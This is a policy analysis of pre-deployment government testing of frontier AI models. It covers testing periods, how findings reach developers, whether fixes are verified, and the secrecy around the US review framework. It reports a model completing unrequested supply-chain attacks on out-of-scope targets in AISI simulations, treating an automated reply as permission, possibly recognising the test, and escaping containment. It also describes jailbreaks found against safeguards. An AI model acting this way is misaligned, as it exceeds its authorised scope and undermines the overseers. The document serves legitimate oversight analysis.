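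The 20 days are meant for the developer's own testing teams and for independent outside evaluators. They don't give AISI or CAISI a right to four weeks with a model. A developer can skip outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to look, so finding an evaluator may take as long as the evaluation, and a developer that starts looking a month before launch won't have time for both.

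AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that miclchen quotes, also states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the code's rules to assess eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Most of the documented periods are much shorter than 20 business days. AISI had only three days with Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the code, because its own staff or other evaluators may have had longer. The GPT-5 period comes closest, since METR received the model exactly four weeks before launch, though it isn't clear that METR had access throughout.

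A minimum testing period in the contract stops a developer from cutting into the evaluator's time when development runs late. Such delays are perhaps the most likely reason for a testing period to shrink, since companies are often most reluctant to move the launch date. A minimum wouldn't guarantee good tests, though, because four weeks with a badly chosen method could be less useful than one week with tests that the evaluator had already tried on similar models.

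### Early checkpoint or finished product

In early August, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). This was sensible, since a developer might still change an early checkpoint after the test.

Late testing leaves little time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before OpenAI released it. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to choose quickly between delaying the launch and rushing a fix. By then, a company has probably told customers and reporters when to expect the model, so even a cautious manager will hope the problem is minor.

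The findings of an early test are easier to act on because the developer can change the training, build a stronger filter or plan a narrower release before announcing a date. Early testing also gives the evaluator time to find and correct faults in its own tests. However, some of the findings will go out of date, and more people will have access to an unreleased model for longer.

Whether to test a late checkpoint or the final model depends partly on what the evaluator is testing. A late checkpoint will often give a reasonable idea of how well a model can hack or answer questions about biology, although further training can still raise its scores. But a developer may finish its filters and account controls only in the last weeks, so attacking them earlier could waste everyone's time, and the final safeguards need a separate test.

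How early testing needs to happen also depends on the planned response to the results. If the government finds that a model is very good at hacking, its main remedy under the order is to fix vulnerable networks. That doesn't require the developer to change the model, so testing late is less of a drawback. AISI more often finds weaknesses in safeguards that the developer has to fix, as it did with GPT-5, so the developer needs those findings earlier.

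Claude Sonnet 4.5's testing had the disadvantages of both early and late testing. AISI received an early snapshot of the model only seven days before launch, so the version it tested might have differed from the final one, and there was hardly any time to address what it found.

A better arrangement would be to test two versions of the model. The developer could hand over a nearly trained checkpoint six to eight weeks before launch, so the evaluator could prepare its tests and look for large jumps in ability. The developer would then provide a near-final version about two weeks before launch. The evaluator would repeat only the tests that had given worrying results and attack the finished safeguards. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, giving snapshots from different stages of training to outside testers, who continued their work after the launch.

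The European code has a similar structure for developers' own assessments. Developers run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, defined for example by elapsed time or by the computing power used in training, and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. Supporting two rounds of outside testing is a burden for a developer preparing a launch, but the second round can be short if the first has gone well.

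### What a delay costs

Developers have a reasonable argument that delay does harm. PBS observed that a longer American window might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving and highly competitive industry, and Trump said he refused to sign the May draft because he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. Hayes and colleagues warned that customers whose products depend on early access to new models could also be at a competitive disadvantage while the government reviews them.

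The delay from testing is easy to overestimate, however, because a test holds up a launch only if it finishes after everything else. Suppose a government test takes four weeks and the developer has three weeks of other work left. The test adds one week if both start on the same day, but all four if the developer finishes its work before the test starts.

Sacks's claim that a 30-day window need not delay releases therefore depends on when the window opens. The claim is plausible if the government accepts a model while the developer is still preparing the launch. But if the government insists on a model that is practically ready to go, as Fortune reported in August, the claim is much less plausible, because the government is in effect asking the developer to wait.

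Delay also hurts a company less if its competitors have to wait too. If every leading American developer had to wait a month, their ranking would hardly change, but exempt open-weight models and foreign rivals could catch up by a month. The effect depends on the size of the lead. A company whose model is only slightly better than its rivals' could lose most of its advantage in 30 days, whereas Mythos was far enough ahead at hacking that a month would probably have made less difference.

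But a developer that finds a serious fault after launch might have to withdraw a product that customers already rely on. A sensible agreement would keep testing short when the early results are unremarkable, and set in advance how many days can be added if a result is worrying. The developer could then plan for the longer period, though testing would often end sooner.

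## How findings reach the developer and what follows

Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that ideally testers find problems, the developer fixes them, and the testers try again before the developer decides whether to release the model. In a few public cases, testers and developers nearly completed this cycle. In many more, outsiders can see what the testers found but not what the developer did about it.

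### From first warning to closure

A complete cycle has six steps: an early warning of any serious finding, a written report, the developer's reply, a fix, a repeat test and a decision to close the matter.

The early warning matters because even AISI's quickest tests can take two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. If a tester finds a dangerous fault on the second day, a call to a named engineer could give the developer most of those two weeks to work on it. The warning will occasionally be a false alarm, since nobody has checked the result yet.

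The written report has to let the developer reproduce the fault. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a position paper by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that in software security, and proposes a standard form for such reports. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it explored the same comparison with the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025. Methods from software security need some adapting, because a bug in ordinary software often appears every time someone repeats the same steps, while a model may fail on one attempt in fifty. The written report therefore needs to give the number of attempts and failures, the exact version of the model, and the safeguards that were on.

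In its reply, the developer can accept the finding, dispute it, or agree that the fault exists but decide not to fix it. A dispute may be reasonable, for example if the testers switched off a filter that no customer can switch off. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to make sure results meant much outside the settings of the test. A written reply with reasons at least lets the evaluator see which position the developer has taken.

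The fix depends on the finding. If testers get past a safeguard, the developer can often adjust it. If they discover that a model is very good at hacking, there may be no fault to repair, and the developer has to strengthen the protections around the model or restrict who can use it. If the model does harmful things that nobody asked for, the developer may need to retrain it, monitor it more closely or confine it better, and will probably need to do all three.

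A repeat test needs far more attempts to show that an attack now rarely works than to show that the fix had some effect. Suppose an attack worked in half of all attempts before the fix. If it now fails ten times in a row, the fix has almost certainly changed something, because an attack that still worked half the time would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. But to be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 failures in a row. Even that result covers only one attack, so a good repeat test also includes new variations on it.

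Finally, someone has to decide when a finding has been resolved. The evaluator is better placed to judge whether a fix worked, even if the developer still decides whether to release the model. The old test can then become a routine check on later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. Whether the fix itself counts as an update that needs a fresh evaluation is a separate question.

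### What the known agreements require

Public descriptions of the British and American agreements contain very little about these steps. When the US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. This describes what the evaluator intends to do but does not require the companies to respond.

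The UK's AI Security Institute wanted enough time to report back to developers before they released a model, and the UK government had earlier promised to share findings "as appropriate". In the US, Executive Order 14409 uses the same phrase about assessments of a model's cyber capabilities.

So the report is the only step with any published basis, and even that is only planned or optional. The public wording sets no deadline for an early warning and doesn't require the developer to reply, fix anything or send the model back for another test. Unpublished terms may be stricter. The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from the companies.

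### The accounts of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describe their work with the two government institutes. These accounts cover some basic questions about the testing in more detail than others.

| Work | Weaknesses reported | Time to fix | Was the fix re-checked? |
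|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two | Within one business day | OpenAI doesn't mention a re-check |
| AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen reports | OpenAI gives no times | Yes for the system as a whole, in repeated rounds |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Five examples, no total | Anthropic gives no times | Testers received newer versions, but Anthropic doesn't describe re-checking particular fixes |

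ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. The two weaknesses were therefore in something customers were already using, so a fast repair mattered. They included conventional software faults, which probably made a one-day repair easier than if OpenAI had needed to retrain a model.

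CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two weaknesses it had found useless to an attacker. Further analysis showed that an attack could succeed about half the time, and CAISI then told OpenAI immediately. If an agreement calls for early warning only of proven attacks, an evaluator in CAISI's position could keep quiet about a weakness while working out whether it matters. A developer would probably rather hear about it sooner, with a note that the evaluator is unsure.

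AISI's work with OpenAI came closer to the full cycle. It began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but it wasn't tied to either launch. AISI probed prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The teams met roughly once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. It also built special test configurations in response to AISI's results.

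By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI's testers could still find ways to beat the whole system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who set off that many alerts.

CEPA's later overview reported that OpenAI had fixed all of the weaknesses before it launched GPT-5. OpenAI itself wrote that it "triaged" more than a dozen reports (sorted them by urgency) and that various reports led to improvements. The two accounts may amount to the same thing, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it had closed every report by launch day.

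CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after the company released the models. Anthropic patched one set of weaknesses. In response to another, it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped one method of attack and left similar ones available. It was still working on the most recent finding when it published its account. Anthropic and the two agencies had daily channels of communication during critical periods.

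The redesign is a good argument against setting a single deadline for every fix. A developer with five days to close a report will choose a patch over a redesign. It would be better to agree on a short deadline for a temporary measure, such as blocking the known method, and a longer one for fixing the underlying weakness.

Both companies chose which cases to describe, and both had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. Both institutes supported the companies' accounts. NIST (2025) referred to "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work, and AISI welcomed the posts and wrote that one purpose of its testing was to help developers strengthen their systems. The institutes know what they reported, so their support is some evidence that the accounts are accurate, but they also benefit if people think the arrangement is a success.

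### A fix that AISI could not verify

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed this. It said the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had verified.

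Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public was relying on a private company "grading its own homework". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had also used outside testers. But AISI had found the weakness, so it was the obvious body to check the repair. Because it could not do so properly, the most important question, whether OpenAI's new safeguards worked, was left open.

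An agreement could prevent this by reserving just a day or two before launch for the evaluator to retest the final version for the serious findings and some variations on them.

If the evaluator gets no access before launch, there is no first test to follow up, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out about Mythos 5.1. A later review can still find problems, but AISI missed the chance to report them in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone used the model.

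### GPT-6 Astra from submission to published results

GPT-6 Astra went to testers in both countries. AISI tested it before the public release. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had also submitted it for the American review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News. Neither side has to publish the review's outcome, so it is hard to know what made it productive.

OpenAI had already concluded from its own tests that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. It wanted to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

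OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026 and published the system card the same day. The card describes stronger safeguards against harmful cyber activity, whether by a user or by the model. OpenAI also began monitoring outside customers' use of Astra with software tools for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' or users' intentions. Similar monitoring inside the company alerts people who can stop the work.

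The card also presents Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes Astra as less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

On 28 September AISI published contrasting results. In its simulations, Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and that the simulation kept the models away from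 live systems.

Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results. OpenAI measured behaviour across ordinary coding work, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to test for one rare and serious kind of failure. A model could behave better in ordinary coding work and still do worse on AISI's test. Part of the difference may also reflect Astra's greater skill, since a weaker model that attempted an attack and failed would not count as having completed one. Skill may not explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models did.

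AISI checked whether unclear instructions were to blame, as OpenAI could fairly have argued. It gave Astra new instructions that explicitly limited the task to a list of local systems, according to Help Net Security. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

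AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thought the model might attempt similar behaviour elsewhere. It noted that OpenAI had designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, and suggested that sandboxing and monitoring might also be needed.

OpenAI's response to this finding is difficult to establish. The safeguards it announced at launch are relevant, especially the monitoring, but in the system card's opening summary OpenAI attributes the stronger protections to Astra's cyber capability and doesn't credit AISI. The card's change log has six entries between 9 and 29 September, which clarify OpenAI's own alignment tests, correct some health results and add information about new products. None mentions AISI's published result, although the last entry came only a day after that result was published.

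AISI tested the model before its release, so it may have told OpenAI about the attacks well before it published them. If so, OpenAI could have used the finding when preparing the launch. An outsider can't tell whether AISI's work led to a particular safeguard or OpenAI would have added it anyway.

The published rates come from runs without the classifiers, so they don't show how well OpenAI's full set of protections would have worked. Resolving the issue would take two more tests. AISI could repeat the simulations with the launch safeguards on to see how often an attack got through. After any retraining, it could repeat them with the safeguards off to see whether the model still attempted the attacks.

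OpenAI's reply was clearer in December, when AISI reported that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the company said AISI had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI had released the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber help and required an extra security review for wider access. This is a sensible answer to the worry that customers will misuse the model, but OpenAI did not dispute what the model can do without those safeguards.

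A developer's right to comment on a draft can also improve the evaluator's report. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI disclosed a mistake in setting up the simulated network, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI found this mistake itself, but a developer's engineers have a strong incentive to look for errors that make their model seem more dangerous than it is.

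### How often companies respond in public

Stephen Casper and three co-authors made a much broader count in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center released in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

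| Stage | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | An adverse finding that met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | A significant risk without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented |

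The last group makes up 86.0% of the 179 significant findings. Companies had documented an adequate response to the other 25, or 14.0%.

Casper and his co-authors used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a safety hazard. These frameworks set out the dangers that companies take seriously, so a company can't easily call a finding trivial if it falls under a danger named in its own framework.

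To be counted as responding to a finding, a company had to describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not qualify. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent appears to meet the definition, because the company described the problem, said it had fixed it and credited CAISI. An unexplained improvement to a classifier would not count, even if it completely solved the problem. AISI's September results for Astra came too late for the study.

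The main limitation follows from that definition, because a private fix leaves no public evidence. The 86.0% is the share of findings without adequate public evidence of a response, so it can't show how many problems companies left unfixed. If they had privately fixed half of the 154, the share with no fix would be 43%. Companies may have good reasons not to publicize a fix, since a detailed account of it can help someone attack a system that still has the same weakness.

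The choice of reports may make companies look less responsive than they are. The researchers could count only published findings. A weakness that AISI reported privately and never mentioned again after it was fixed would be missing, and developers probably respond best in cases like these. The headline figure also combines findings from government institutes with those from academics who may never have had a contact at the company, so it isn't a response rate for AISI or CAISI. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

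Other errors could have the opposite effect, because a documented response may not work. OpenAI publicly said that it had dealt with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm this. If some of the 25 adequate responses didn't work, the share of unsolved problems would be higher than the companies' statements suggest.

Governments' public response was little better than that of companies. The researchers found some policy use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19%), and only one case involved binding action. This weakens the idea that regulators are quietly compensating for companies' inaction, although a classified response would not be publicly visible, and neither would a company's private fix.

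The study can't show how often developers repair faults, but it does show that outsiders usually cannot check. This is a problem in itself because the system depends on trust.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers also compared outside AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

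According to the September 2025 accounts, both institutes had good access and the developers were willing to make repairs, but verification was clear in only part of the work. With GPT-5.5, AISI had access and the developer responded, but AISI could not verify the repair. In both cases, the later steps depended on whatever the developer and evaluator arranged. A formal mechanism would require the developer to respond to a serious finding, make any agreed repair and let someone check it, even close to launch.

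The comparison with food inspection is weaker where it assumes an agreed standard. A food inspector can often measure contamination against a legal limit, but no comparable limit exists for how often a model may attempt an unrequested attack in a simulation. Zero is an obvious limit, but no finite number of runs can prove that a model meets it, and the measured rate depends on how the testers designed the simulation.

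Oversight bodies in established industries usually also have legal powers, whereas AISI describes itself as "not a regulator". Giving evaluators the power to order repairs would turn them into regulators and might require them to be much surer of their results. Under a duty to respond, the developer would only have to say what it intended to do and why, and could still argue that the evaluator was wrong.

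For a serious finding, the agreement might require the developer to acknowledge the warning within one working day and reply in writing within five. If the developer promised a fix before launch, the evaluator would get time to test the fix. If the developer decided not to fix the problem, a named executive would have to sign the explanation. None of these terms requires a scientific advance, and the terms on testing fixes and signing explanations would have produced useful evidence about GPT-5.5.

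### The case for private, voluntary feedback

Evaluators can plausibly reply that companies share more when feedback is private and voluntary. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described outside evaluators as a "constructive partner" to developers. In their work together, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and its private guidance on biological misuse. A company might hesitate to share such material with a body that could use any weakness it found against the company.

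*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines evaluators working inside companies, describes a similar trade-off. An exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw, may make companies more willing to take part, but also lets them block publication of adverse findings entirely.

Some evidence suggests that companies will accept less control than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, though the published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The example doesn't entirely answer the evaluators' concern, because METR is a non-profit and a company may worry more about what a government will do with bad news.

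The argument also confuses private feedback with voluntary feedback. An agreement could require a developer to answer AISI in confidence and to send a repaired safeguard back for testing, without telling an attacker anything. Confidentiality would protect the candid exchanges that evaluators value, and the requirement would prevent a serious report from going unanswered.

Any duty in a voluntary agreement must be light enough that companies will still sign. Developers can decline to take part, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its launch. But replying promptly and having serious faults retested would not be a large new burden for OpenAI, which met AISI about once a week in the summer of 2025 and submitted its safeguards for repeated testing.

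## Who else sees the terms and results, and which government tests first

A developer that tells an evaluator about its weaknesses in confidence will want to know who else will hear about them. The public may want to see the terms of testing and the results. Rival developers may want to see the terms because they could soon face the same review, and other governments may want access to the model itself. In 2026 the Trump administration withheld something from each of these groups, and for a few weeks in the autumn it reportedly asked two developers not to give AISI their new models.

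### A finished framework that stayed private

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to complete the voluntary framework for reviewing models, and they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House still chose not to publish it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a spokesperson as saying that officials were not going to "broadcast them to everyone" just because things were unclassified.

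Officials briefed selected companies on 4 August. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the draft was an early one. Outsiders can't tell how much the leading developers shaped the terms of their own review.

In early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported a letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology the same week, which may be the same one. The White House did not respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment.

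### The lawsuit and the 60 withheld pages

The Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, had meanwhile filed a request on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

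*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. Allen argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, and that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Allen also claims that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". That is hard to judge from outside because it depends on how voluntary the framework is. A president can invite companies to cooperate without a new law, but would need legal authority to stop a release. The framework's text would help to settle the question.

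The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse that the order set up for software flaws. On 30 October the ONCD refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* broke the news on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which came to 60 pages:

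| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege for internal government communications |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privilege for internal government communications |
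| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

It is odd to claim the national security exemption for the framework itself. The exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August the White House was defending its right to keep unclassified material private. Officials may have classified the document since then, or it may contain classified passages that they left out when they briefed companies. But the ONCD also said it could not separate out any part for release, even though the published order already outlines the framework.

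The privilege claim also has a weakness, because courts generally don't let an agency treat a document as internal deliberation once it has become settled policy. But the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

The index shows that developers submit confidential customer lists to the ONCD, and that officials tell them which customers may have a covered model early. The officials' first message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and a day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

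As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Congress may get the documents first. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and several have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's links with the industry. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to Congress, although the president could claim executive privilege. Congress would also have many subjects to look into besides the framework, including chip exports to China.

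Until someone releases the framework's text, the public cannot know what participating developers have to do, which companies take part, or what standard officials apply to a model. The public also cannot know whether the framework requires another review when a developer improves a model that officials have already reviewed. Anonymous accounts of the August meeting supply only some of this information.

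### Developers and customers outside the talks

Semafor pointed out that companies that missed the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Suppose a smaller developer is about to finish a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the leaders' models. If it opted in, it would be accepting conditions it has not read, which might include restrictions on its own engineers. Its larger rivals already know the conditions and can plan their launches around them.

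Officials could fix this easily by giving the seven pages to any developer that signs a confidentiality agreement. The public still wouldn't see them, but competitors would start from the same information. Officials have already discussed the framework with several companies that are fierce rivals, so telling a few more would add little risk.

Organisations hoping to become trusted partners are in a similar position. The government has a reasonable argument for hiding the names of those it has cleared. A developer's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and a list of organisations holding an unreleased hacking model would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming anyone.

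### What CAISI and AISI publish

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The article relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. The White House spokeswoman it quoted praised Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but did not deny the instruction. The article's sources said some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

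Later reporting confirms the halt. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. This description is slightly too broad, because the centre put its name to guidance on AI agents that autumn. It seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models. The evidence about who ordered the halt is weaker, since it still comes from unnamed people. The halt has lasted well beyond the completion of the framework, so it no longer looks like a brief pause while officials settled the rules.

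Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and it has no permanent director.

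AISI has continued to publish results about named models, including some awkward for developers, such as attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out without being asked to. It also published an account of its failure to contain the agents it was testing in July. But AISI decides what to leave out, and readers can't see how many findings it has withheld or why. It also needs developers' consent to test their next models, which gives it a reason to be tactful. AISI is still much more open than CAISI, but it falls well short of full disclosure.

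### How much secrecy the arguments support

The Associated Press compared AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is useful, but publishing a working jailbreak helps people misuse the model, a risk that crash results don't carry. AISI therefore usually gives the success rate and a general description of the failure, without the prompts that produced it. This was enough for readers to see that Astra had done worse on one of AISI's tests than they might have expected from OpenAI's own, broader results.

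Even with a published score, outsiders can only partly check the result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may book the correct flight but make a serious mistake on the way, which a tester would notice only by reading every step. Checking a government's result properly would likewise require the transcripts, which can contain dangerous material, test questions or a developer's secrets. Cleared outside reviewers could read them, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed for the classified cyber tests.

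An evaluator can publish some results without making developers less candid. OpenAI kept submitting models after AISI had published findings about earlier ones. AISI showed the company its findings before publishing them and left out sensitive details, which probably helped.

The reasons for secrecy are strong for the test tasks, unrepaired flaws and customers' names, more debatable for the thresholds, and weak for the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, how a developer can challenge the result or whether a minor update needs another review. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of this kind should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye", and officials could explain the procedure without releasing any test questions.

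A developer and an evaluator can settle much of this themselves before testing starts. They could list which agencies will receive the full report, which will get only a summary, and what either side may publish. They could also agree that the evaluator may publicly describe a serious flaw once the developer has fixed it or a set number of days has passed, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, the developer could delay publication indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed.

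### How AISI lost early access and regained it

Other governments want the models themselves as well as documents, and in September 2026 Britain found it could no longer count on getting them. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, although similar American bodies had received it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites Bloomberg reporting that AISI got no explanation. British officials told the *Financial Times* they suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

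On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. ITPro, citing Politico's sources, reported that the request came from the ONCD. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, Washington may have influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1 more than Anthropic did. But AISI had tested Astra before its release on 3 September. Either the American review of Astra finished early enough to leave AISI some time, or officials had not applied the policy as consistently as the quotation suggests.

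Accounts of the request differ on whether the companies could share models with AISI at any point before release. In CNA's version, the companies had to wait for the American review. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the *Telegraph*, describes a request not to share models with AISI before release at all. The two versions have the same effect if the American review ends on launch day. The companies had already launched the September models by the time Politico's report appeared, so AISI could no longer test them before release.

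It was only a request, but after the export controls in June the companies had reason to take it seriously.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in a speech in London that AISI would be able to evaluate leading models before release. The *Telegraph* credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together.

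The announcement left some doubt about what Britain had secured. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express, but the September reports had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. American officials and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither government appears to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether AISI now gets models at the same time as American testers or has to wait until they finish a shorter review.

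OpenAI said in December that AISI had tested the company's newest model before release, which suggests that early access is working for at least one of the two companies. The arrangement is still fragile because AISI relies on the goodwill of developers and, as events in September showed, of the American government. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should prove its value in ways that depend less on its relationships with developers.

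### One government first, or both together

The White House said it went first to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because when one government tests alone, fewer people have access to a dangerous model, and officials can decide what to fix without consulting an ally. AISI also lost control of agents in July, which gave Washington another reason for caution, although similar failures had occurred in outside tests that the developers had commissioned.

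But making AISI wait doesn't give American defenders more time. Their time depends on when other customers and the public get the model, and a developer can delay those releases while British testers examine it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, giving AISI access adds a few dozen users at most. British and American organisations also run much of the same software, so a flaw that AISI reports early can be fixed in both countries.

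Testing in turn also takes longer. If the American review lasts 30 days and AISI needs 14, the two take 44 days one after the other but only 30 if they run together. If the developer hands over the model 30 days before a fixed launch date and the American review goes first, AISI has no time to test before launch. Companies that worry about delay therefore have a commercial reason to prefer parallel testing, if they have enough engineers to support two teams at once.

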